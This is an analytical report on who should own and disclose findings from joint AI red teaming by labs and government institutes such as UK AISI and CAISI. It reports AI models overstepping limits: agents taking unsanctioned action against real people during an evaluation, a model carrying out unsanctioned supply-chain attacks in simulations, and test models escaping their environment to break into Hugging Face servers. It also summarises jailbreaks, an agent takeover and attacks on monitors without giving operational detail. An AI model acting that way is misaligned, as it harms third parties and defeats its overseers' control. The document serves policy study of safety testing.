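# Who should own the findings when AI labs and governments red team together

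## What joint red teaming produces, and what it means to own it

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it, with permission, to find its failures before others do. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and computer-security firms adopted it long before anyone applied it to AI. Testers send the model requests, either by hand or with programs that send thousands, and try to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. They may also try to make the model act against its user, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

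Definitions of AI red teaming differ somewhat. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes a 2023 US executive order that called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *AI Red Teaming*, a paper from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation, which would exclude a company attacking its own product. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), red teaming has no agreed scope, structure or criteria, so two exercises with that name can produce quite different outputs.

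Much of this work is now joint, with the labs (the companies that develop the most capable models) letting outsiders attack their systems and report back. This is called a pre-deployment test if it happens before the model's public release. The outsiders most want to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of presenting a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls one universal if the same method works across many different requests. Davies, writing from the government side in *State of Jailbreaks*, adds a practical requirement that the method carry a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, rather than produce a single toxic reply. Testers are still finding universal jailbreaks. CNAS reports that in April 2026 British government testers found one for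 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

### Who takes part

The lab provides the model and a kind of access that no real attacker has. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave government testers unprotected versions of its models, prototypes of its safeguards, documents on how those safeguards fit together, and the live scores of its classifiers (separate AI systems that watch for harmful exchanges). In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI describes switching off the system that bans suspicious accounts and letting testers read the reasoning of its internal monitors. This access matters for ownership because the findings contain some of the lab's own secrets, and a tester often cannot describe a flaw fully without describing the defence around it.

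Two government institutes do most of the official testing that the labs have described. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and in 2026 became CAISSI, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) spells out as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institutes bring specialists in weapons, intelligence and computer security, and they can draw on information that the state does not share. In July 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with an attack on the model itself, CAISI achieved a takeover that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's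 biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports over a few months.

The institutes also serve both governments and developers. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives its purposes as informing governments about risk and helping developers strengthen their systems. These purposes are usually compatible, but they conflict when a lab wants to repair something quietly and a minister wants to know how bad it was. The US government also can't simply insist on a test. In *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, Wang (2026) reported in August that the American scheme was voluntary and that the White House had released neither the document nor the metrics.

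Contractors supply labour and test material to both AI labs and governments. Scale AI published a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with staff at outsourcing firms hired to attack other companies' systems, who saw their job as finding technical risks.

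Anthropic found that its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they report under the company's rules, bring in many varied reports from independent researchers, while expert teams are better at subtle attacks. Independent researchers can also compare rival labs' models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimated costs differed by more than a factor of one hundred. FAR.AI also does pre-deployment testing for labs, so whether it can publish its findings may depend on whether it is working independently or for a lab.

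### What an exercise leaves behind

A red-teaming exercise produces at least seven different things that belong in separate categories, though people speak of them as a single "finding."

The attack method, the general recipe, is the most dangerous item because anyone who has it can use it, and it may work on models its finder never tested. Defenders can also learn the most from it. One universal jailbreak from government testers disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of just patching the one vulnerability. Any other lab with a similar design would have needed to learn the same lesson.

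Prompts and transcripts record the exact requests and the model's answers. They serve as evidence, because a lab that has only a summary may be unable to reproduce the problem or may choose to doubt it. But someone can also use a working prompt without knowing why it works, and instructions for a weapon remain just as harmful after the lab fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, therefore want full prompts and harmful outputs to stay confidential even when a researcher is free to describe the work in general terms.

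The tester usually wants to keep the test questions secret from the lab, because training a model on them would raise its score without making it safer. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for "non-logging guarantees", promises that the lab will not record what the testers send. The institute wants to share enough for the lab to trust the results without giving away its whole method. Good questions are expensive to write, and the tester can reuse them on the next model if they haven't leaked.

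Scores are the easiest findings to publish safely, and often the most embarrassing. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), writing for Scale AI in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, put 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to a range of models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading lab did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. These figures don't reveal any attack techniques, though they do show an attacker which models to try first. Because the scores depend heavily on what counts as a violation, the paper recommends defining that before testing begins and scoring the request separately from the answer.

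A severity judgement turns scores into a claim about how much the flaw matters. A draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 has five levels, from zero (informational) to four (critical), and adds up marks on four axes:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
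- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

A jailbreak's severity rating can change even when the model doesn't. In the company's example, a jailbreak that uncovers a famous software flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw, but would rate as zero today, when every scanner detects it. Confidentiality also affects the rating, because a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last axis, so publishing it can raise its severity.

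Much can depend on how severe a flaw is judged to be. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", but the administration took it far more seriously. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then temporarily withdrew it for everyone. CNAS notes that the two sides never agreed on how severe the flaw was. In ordinary bug bounties, the lab grades the flaw itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that outsiders often cannot see the criteria.

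The report summarizes all this in prose for people who will never read a transcript. Its value comes from interpreting the results, but this also makes it vulnerable, because a small cut can change the meaning while leaving each number true. As a partial protection, the AI Security Institute says its staff write down the methods and the general form of the headline claims before they get access to the model. A report can also expose the lab's commercial plans or the design of its safeguards.

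The last product is the fix. Usually only the lab can make it, but other labs may need it just as much. A detailed account of the fix also points to the original vulnerability, which matters if rivals have not fixed theirs. Someone also has to check that the fix works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a routine of reproducing each reported jailbreak, countering it and testing again. If the tester has had to surrender or delete the attack, only the lab can run the second test.

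### Ownership as a bundle of rights

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of separate rights that different people can hold at once. Legal title is one of those rights, and it fits findings badly. Copyright protects the wording of a report, and perhaps a long and original prompt, but never the idea behind an attack. A patent can cover a new technical method but requires publishing it, which defeats the purpose if the method is a way to extract weapons advice. Trade-secret law protects valuable information only while the holder keeps it secret, and gives the holder no claim against a stranger who discovers the same thing independently. A more basic difficulty is that a finding is largely a fact about somebody else's product. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between ordinary vulnerability disclosure and AI security, lists both intellectual property and "the ownership of a vulnerability"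 among the unresolved problems.

The other rights in the bundle are rights of control, which decide what happens in practice. The first is the right to know, which even the lab does not hold automatically. The AI Security Institute wrote that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might touch national security. The right to use a finding covers training a better safeguard, briefing a minister or testing the next model. Whoever holds the right to pass it on decides whether a rival lab with the same flaw hears of it. The right to withhold it is the right to tell nobody. A right to edit usually takes the form of a right of review, a clause that lets the lab read a tester's report before publication and sometimes change or block it. The last two are the right to publish and the right to set the date, which are separate because a party may win permission to publish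 and still have to wait a year to use it.

Control over publication usually matters more than legal ownership, because a researcher could hold the copyright in a submission and still be unable to publish any of it. In the bug-bounty terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, OpenAI places "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic forbids participants in its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its express consent.

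US law gives no copyright to what federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone may copy a CAISI report once it is published. But that right is of little use while reports stay unpublished, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research.

Courts are also better at remedying ownership disputes than disclosure mistakes. A judge can decide who owns a finding years later and award money, but can't make a published jailbreak secret again or go back and warn users about a flaw that was kept secret too long. For most findings, then, the disclosure clause is the first one to read. Ownership does matter for items with resale value, chiefly a contractor's test questions and perhaps a tool for finding attacks automatically.

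In conventional security testing, the parties sign a "rules of engagement" document before the attack starts. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), these rules set expectations for disclosure, repair and the timing of publication, and protect testers who act in good faith. The paper recommends that the host permit publication after a grace period. It finds that AI red teams often have no explicit mechanism of this kind. Where the parties have written nothing down, the lab probably makes the final decision, since it controls who gets access next time.

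### An invented case

In this invented case, a lab plans to release a model in twenty days and has let a government institute test it.

| Day | What happens | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A government tester finds a universal jailbreak. It gets harmful answers to 70 of 100 test questions, and it also works on two rivals' models, which the public can already use. | Who hears about it, and does anyone tell the rivals? |
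| 20 | The lab releases the model on schedule. | Do buyers and users learn that a serious flaw is open? |
| 35 | A partial fix cuts the harmful answers to 8 of 100. | Is that a repair, and may anyone now publish? |
| 50 | An independent group, under no agreement with the lab or the institute, finds something similar. | Does the secret still protect anybody? |

From day 20 to day 35, the public can use a model that one government tester knows how to break. The rivals' customers are exposed from day 0, and the first lab's fix doesn't help them unless somebody passes on the method or the remedy to the rivals.

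The drop from 70 to 8 may be a success, but that depends on which eight questions still work, since one complete answer about a nerve agent would matter more than dozens about shoplifting. It also depends on whether the lab saw the hundred questions while building the fix. If it did, it may have blocked only those questions, and the attack could work on more than 8 of a fresh hundred. Only someone who has both the attack and a set of questions the lab hasn't seen can check this.

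Until day 50, the lab could fairly defend secrecy by saying that the tester had inside access and that ordinary attackers would struggle to repeat the attack. The second group then succeeded without that access. If it could do so in fifty days, people with worse intentions may have done so too, and they would not have reported it.

One answer to who should have made these decisions is the lab, which built the model and is the only party able to repair it. Another is the government, whose tester made the discovery and which has to answer for public safety, including the safety of the rivals' customers. A third is the finder, who could publish once a deadline had passed, although in this case there are two finders, and only the one on day 0 is a civil servant. The last is a law that divides ownership, so that no single party owns the whole finding and the attack method, the scores and the publication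 date could each fall under a different rule.

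## How labs and governments have shared test results since 2023

Governments started testing unreleased AI models before anyone had said publicly who would control the results. The arrangement goes back to November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration there. According to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), a smaller group of 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. An evaluation is any structured measurement of what a model can or will do, and red teaming is one way to carry it out.

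No law compelled the labs to take part. From the start, each of them could answer an unwelcome publication by withholding its next model.

### Britain's first rules

Three months later, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) came closest to setting a publication rule. The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would not call any system safe, did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to labs, and took no responsibility for a lab's decision to release a model.

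Those exceptions serve different parties. A lab can ask for secrecy because a result exposes its technology, and a ministry can ask because a result concerns weapons, while "sensitive" could cover almost anything. The policy does not name anyone to settle disputed cases or mention a right of review, although a lab would presumably have to see a draft before claiming anything in it as proprietary. One of the institute's three founding functions was to share information with policymakers, other countries, companies, academics and the public, but the policy does not specify how much each would get.

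The same document gives some idea of what a "select portion" meant in practice. Before the summit, UK AISI had worked with a contractor, Faculty AI, to get past the safeguards of existing models. Basic prompting succeeded immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In a separate exercise, the institute's own staff asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. UK AISI published these conclusions without naming the models it had tested.

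UK AISI had begun testing models before release by 5 February 2024, when an entry on its *Blog* mentioned the work. In that year's Budget, the Chancellor announced that the institute had tested one of the most advanced models before its launch. UK AISI repeated the news in its May progress report without naming the model or giving any results, and promised to share more "in due course".

In May 2024, UK AISI published its first technical results, from April tests of five publicly available models, which it did not name. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous operation and safeguards. The main finding on safeguards was that even basic jailbreaks worked.

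UK AISI did not need a lab's permission for this exercise, because anyone could have attacked the same models. It still chose not to reveal which company had the weakest defences. The finding that the whole group had a problem was useful to policymakers, but it could not help a hospital or bank choose between the five. The institute may have been protecting its access to the same companies' unreleased models.

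In April 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, for anyone to use. Outsiders could then use the government's testing software, but they still couldn't see its test questions or most of its results.

### The American agreements and the joint reports

The US institute's first agreement to share findings was with its UK counterpart. The two countries signed it on 1 April 2024. According to UK AISI, the institutes would test models jointly and share research insights, model access and staff.

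On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that houses the institute.) Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with the company on measuring and reducing risks, and would send it feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration" with UK AISI.

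By that description, a finding had three certain or likely recipients: the American institute, the lab whose model it concerned, and the British institute. The announcement does not mention telling a rival lab whose model has the same flaw, or publishing the finding. The memoranda were voluntary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted them with a California bill from the same summer, which would have penalized companies that broke its rules.

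Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes published a joint report on their pre-deployment test of it four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December, and the institutes published a joint report on it 13 days later, on 18 December. They issued both reports under their own names and named the models they had tested. Six months earlier, UK AISI had been unwilling to name even models that were already on the market.

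The Sonnet report covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. It found that, in most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards the American team tested. The o1 report covered the first three subjects but not safeguards, so customers had no equivalent result for OpenAI's model.

Both reports were published after the models had been released. A company that adopted Sonnet on its release day had to wait four weeks to read what two governments had found in it. The August announcement does not specify whether Anthropic or OpenAI could see a draft or ask for cuts before publication.

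Reports like these contain mostly scores. Accounts of how someone defeated a particular safeguard are harder to publish, and in 2025 the institutes left the labs to publish them.

### The labs describe their own flaws

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a post on what government red teams had found in their products.

OpenAI's post describes a single flaw more precisely. CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI's staff at first thought the weaknesses were useless because other protections stood in the way. They found a way around those protections only after further analysis, using ChatGPT Agent itself as an assistant. This is a good argument for letting testers keep what they find, since a lab that stopped investigating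 after the first, harmless-looking report would have missed the serious problem.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the cycle repeated, with meetings roughly every week. Some of the resulting reports led to product changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforces its policies or to extra training for the classifiers. OpenAI also reported that UK AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried it.

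Anthropic described a wider range of weaknesses in less detail. The testers examined successive versions of the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic said it had patched one group of flaws and used others to improve its detection systems. The testers had also built an automated system that refines attacks, and had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic wrote that it was using this result to improve its safeguards, which suggests the repair was still under way when the post appeared.

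Readers can't tell from either post how long the public had been using a product with a known flaw. OpenAI gave a month, a repair time and a success rate for the ChatGPT Agent flaws, but no such figures for the British findings. Anthropic gave none for any of its flaws. OpenAI also didn't reproduce the vulnerability reports it had received, so outsiders can't compare its account with what the testers wrote.

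The institutes added almost nothing to the companies' posts. The AI Security Institute published a short note welcoming the posts and referring readers to them, and NIST (2025) did the same on 25 September. In effect, the companies wrote the public account of the flaws in their own products, and the institutes that had found the flaws endorsed it. The posts may well be accurate, and they told the public more about actual weaknesses than a table of scores would have. But they appeared after most of the repairs were finished, when both companies could present the episode as a success. A flaw that a lab had failed to fix would have been a harder test of the arrangement.

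### Named models in British reports

Meanwhile, UK AISI became more willing to publish under its own name. On 26 November 2025 it reported on tests of three Claude models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer or user wants. The models included a pre-release copy of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier. In spring 2026 the institute published evaluations of the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on such tasks.

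On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. OpenAI's cooperation is voluntary, so the report is some evidence that a government tester can publish critical findings about a named product and keep working with labs. One report can't show how many other critical findings went unpublished.

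UK AISI has published other kinds of findings. In December 2025 it pooled two years of evaluations into a report on trends, which gives the public something useful from tests whose individual results may never be published. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic had mentioned a broadly similar automated attack system five months earlier. In July 2026 UK AISI drew general lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.

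In 2026 UK AISI also had to disclose a failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute had as much reason to want secrecy as Anthropic, which made the model involved, Mythos 5. It published an incident report, described the changes it had made to its security, and on 23 October explained why the model had behaved as it did.

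The 2024 policy promised only a selection of results, and an outsider still cannot tell how much of the institute's work these reports represent.

### New agreements and a halt in Washington

The United States moved the other way in 2026. On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said NIST had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. A spokesperson quoted in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements now "reflect updated MOUs".

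The announcement describes a wider group of officials seeing the results than the 2024 announcement did. Evaluators from across government could take part in tests, and a task force of officials from several agencies regularly gave feedback. Testing could take place in classified environments, and labs often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The stated aims were to share information, prompt voluntary improvements to products, and give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. The announcement does not mention Britain, which had a role in the 2024 announcement, or include any commitment to publish.

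NIST also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had still not released. NIST did not list the evaluations.

Officials later took down some of the paperwork, according to press reports. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited those reports in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, asking why CAISI had removed documentation about its testing agreements. He did not specify which documents were removed. NIST had already emailed the May announcement to subscribers, so copies of it existed outside the agency, but it is a press summary and contains none of the clauses that would decide a dispute.

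*White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (Gil, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story, based on unnamed sources, about a halt to publication in June. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put a new executive order into effect. The pause reportedly came amid growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and share its results inside government. When the *Journal* asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

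Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to allow CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The labs were in a weak position because, as Budd noted, the new order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share certain classified assessments with developers.

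Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, about six weeks after the order became known. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to let anyone download the model within days. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

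The text of that report names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but repeatedly refers to the leading American systems as a group, the "most cyber-capable" models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability, so the comparison does not show how well those safeguards work. The public learned of a safeguard failure in Kimi K3 within a week of its release, but has no comparable American government report on the safeguards of the models that most Americans use.

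Even CAISI's reports on Chinese models came to cover less. In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether such models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna cited reports that CAISI had dropped this subject from its latest evaluations, and asked what justified blocking its assessments.

Officials had presented the pause as temporary. In early August the White House said it had finished the review framework the order required, but in November ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research. Scale AI could still publish its chemistry test with the center in October, but a contractor's test questions differ from the government's findings about a particular model, and they can't embarrass anyone until someone uses them to test a model.

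### The terms that remain unknown

None of the announcements from 2024 or 2026 answers the ordinary questions a lawyer would ask about a testing contract. NIST described the agreements without quoting them, and the text of the American memoranda does not appear to be public. The following terms are therefore unknown:

- **Title.** Who owns the transcripts, the attack tools and the written reports, and whether a lab gains any right in a test that CAISI built using the lab's confidential documents.
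- **Confidentiality.** What the government must keep secret, for how long, and whether the duty ends once the lab has fixed the flaw.
- **Review.** Whether a lab can read a report before publication, and whether it may then correct it, cut it or block it.
- **Retention.** How long the institute may keep prompts, model outputs and the lab's internal documents, and whether the lab may keep a record of the government's questions.
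- **Onward use.** Whether another agency that joins a test may use the findings for its own purposes, such as buying decisions or enforcement.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably required confidentiality clauses, because they gave the testers details of their defences that would be valuable to a competitor or a criminal. UK AISI's policy of withholding proprietary information also suggests this. But a duty to protect a lab's secrets is much narrower than a power for the lab to block a report, and the public evidence doesn't establish that any lab has that power.

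The renegotiation makes it riskier to guess the agreements' terms, because the 2026 versions may not allow what the 2024 memoranda did. The 2024 memoranda permitted at least two named reports within four months. CAISI's silence since June is not evidence of the new terms, because the White House reportedly ordered it, and that order would have had the same effect under any contract.

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has produced little so far. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the terms of the newer review framework, which are separate from CAISI's agreements. The government released 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later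 declined to produce key documents.

### Exercises with more open results

Some testing in 2023 was more open. That August, three months before Bletchley, a public exercise at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, let anyone attending attack language models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House supported the exercise, in which about 2,200 people produced more than 17,000 conversations on subjects from false political claims to leaked credit-card numbers.

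The organizers released a report and a set of the conversations in spring 2024, about eight months later. They kept the models anonymous, as UK AISI would do that May, but gave researchers the transcripts, which neither government institute has done on a similar scale. The organizers had said in advance that they would release data, so the companies that agreed to take part had little ground to object.

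The comparison somewhat favors DEF CON, because its participants had less than an hour each, worked with models that were already public, and mostly elicited falsehoods, bias and minor security lapses. Transcripts of that sort can do limited harm. A transcript of an expert getting weapons advice from an unprotected model could do more, and an eight-month embargo would be too short if the method still worked. Labs and governments could still follow DEF CON in settling the release terms before the first attack.

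Government institutes have also tested models together as an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, used a version of Meta's Llama that anyone could download, so the testers didn't need private access from a lab and had no confidential material to protect. A later exercise on AI agents, which UK AISI reported on 17 July 2025, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Its stated purpose was to improve testing methods.

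Ten governments can share testing methods much more easily than vulnerabilities. A finding that two institutes get different scores because they wrote their instructions differently helps every tester without damaging any company. The network's results are therefore weak evidence of whether its members would tell each other about an unpatched universal jailbreak. Some bilateral agreements may go further. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings, though the public summary does not specify whether that includes flaws in particular models.

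A lab can open its records to outsiders without government involvement, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. On 26 August, according to Protect Democracy, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and the investigators published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. The public had two accounts of the failure within about six weeks. However, OpenAI chose the investigators, and it could hardly have kept the break-in quiet because another company had already been affected.

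The table compares these exercises. Where the lab's share of the results is uncertain, the second column lists only the holders that the public record supports.

| Exercise | Who held the full results | What the public got | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON public exercise, August 2023 | The organizers | A report and conversations, with models anonymous | About eight months |
| UK AISI's first pre-deployment test | UK AISI | The news that it had happened | Unclear, since UK AISI gave no test date |
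| UK AISI's test of five public models, April 2024 | UK AISI | Headline results, with models anonymous | About a month |
| Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | The US and UK institutes | A report naming the model | Four weeks after release |
| Joint test of o1, 2024 | The US and UK institutes | A report naming the model | Thirteen days after release |
| CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI and OpenAI | OpenAI's own account | About two months |
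| UK AISI's attacks on OpenAI's biological safeguards, from May 2025 | UK AISI and OpenAI | OpenAI's summary, without the individual reports | Up to four months |
| US and UK attacks on Anthropic's classifiers | The two institutes and Anthropic | Anthropic's summary | Unclear, since Anthropic gave no dates for the findings |
| International test of AI agents, 2025 | The participating institutes | A report on testing methods | Unclear |
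| UK AISI's test of a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | UK AISI | A report naming the model | Two days after release |
| CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, to May 2026 | CAISI, with other agencies taking part in some | A total, and reports on selected models | Varies, and many may never appear |
| Joint test of Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | A report naming the Chinese models, with the leading US models unnamed in its text | One week after release |
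| Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research seeing transcripts | Separate reports from OpenAI and the investigators | About six weeks |

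## The case for the lab controlling the findings

In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves wrote the public accounts of flaws that government testers had found in their products. People who favour lab control think this is roughly how disclosure should work. The company that built the model would receive every finding first, decide who else hears of it, and decide whether and when to publish it. Testers could publish only with the company's consent.

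Part of the argument is about property. The lab paid to train the model and didn't have to let anyone test it before release. Similarly, a surveyor gives the report to the client who hired them and doesn't publish it. This comparison fits an unreleased model fairly well. It fits a public model less well, because testing one is more like a motoring magazine buying a car and crash-testing it, and the magazine owns those results.

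A better argument is that only the lab can retrain the model or rebuild its safeguards, and on a hosted service the fix reaches every customer at once. Makers of ordinary software have to tell the public about a flaw because each user must install the update, but users of ChatGPT or Claude have nothing to install. OpenAI's (2025) policy on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, fits this reasoning. OpenAI generally does not reserve a number for a problem on its own servers, and the policy excludes jailbreaks altogether. Customers could still act on a warning, though, by adding their own filter or keeping the model away from sensitive work.

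Repairs can also be slow. When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, jailbreaks did not qualify. Bugcrowd, the bounty platform, explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). If that is right, an outsider can't set a sensible deadline in advance. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day, but one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards.

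Publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers exploit it. OpenAI gives this as its reason for asking people who find flaws to wait before disclosing them: "Keeping the vulnerability non-public can help protect our users and systems". The worry is greater for a jailbreak, which anyone can copy and paste, than for most software flaws.

The last argument concerns trade secrets, since a report on an unreleased model can show competitors the lab's plans and defences.

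These arguments justify secrecy for different lengths of time. The need to fix a flaw justifies it only until the fix works, and most secrets about an unreleased model need protection only until launch. Details of the safeguards' design stay sensitive for longer, but an editor can cut them from a report and publish the rest. Only the property argument, which is the weakest, supports permanent control over a whole finding.

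### The legal tools

A lab that wants to keep a finding private has several laws and contracts to choose from, and each covers different people.

**Trade-secret law** protects the lab's own information. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who took it by improper means or disclosed it in breach of a duty of secrecy, but reverse engineering is lawful. The safeguard designs that Anthropic showed to government testers would probably qualify, while a jailbreak that a stranger finds in a public chatbot probably would not, because it was never the lab's secret.

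The same Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That helps a whistleblower who has seen fraud, but it does less for a tester who has found a dangerous flaw, since selling a model that someone can jailbreak is not usually illegal.

**Non-disclosure agreements** bind only the people who sign them, but they can cover information that is not a trade secret, including the fact that a test took place. To enforce one, the lab can ask a court for damages or an order against publication, but withholding the tester's reward or next invitation is cheaper. These agreements usually make exceptions for information that is already public and for disclosures that the law requires.

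**Terms of service** bind everyone who opens an account. OpenAI's 2024 terms gave users whatever rights OpenAI had in the model's outputs but forbade them to bypass its safety measures. A researcher could therefore own a transcript but have broken the contract by producing it. The lab can then close the account, unless it has promised good-faith researchers a safe harbour. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety testing.

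**The Trade Secrets Act** makes it a crime for a US federal employee to disclose, without legal authority, information learned on the job about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. This includes what officials learn by examining a company themselves, so the Act can apply even when CAISI's staff did the testing. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee loses the job. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the Act, but it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

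Prosecutions are rare, but the Act probably still makes officials cautious, because they can be criminally charged for publishing too much. Labs face no penalty for marking too much of a document as confidential. The Act does not apply to UK AISI, whose duties to the labs come mainly from contract and the English law of confidence.

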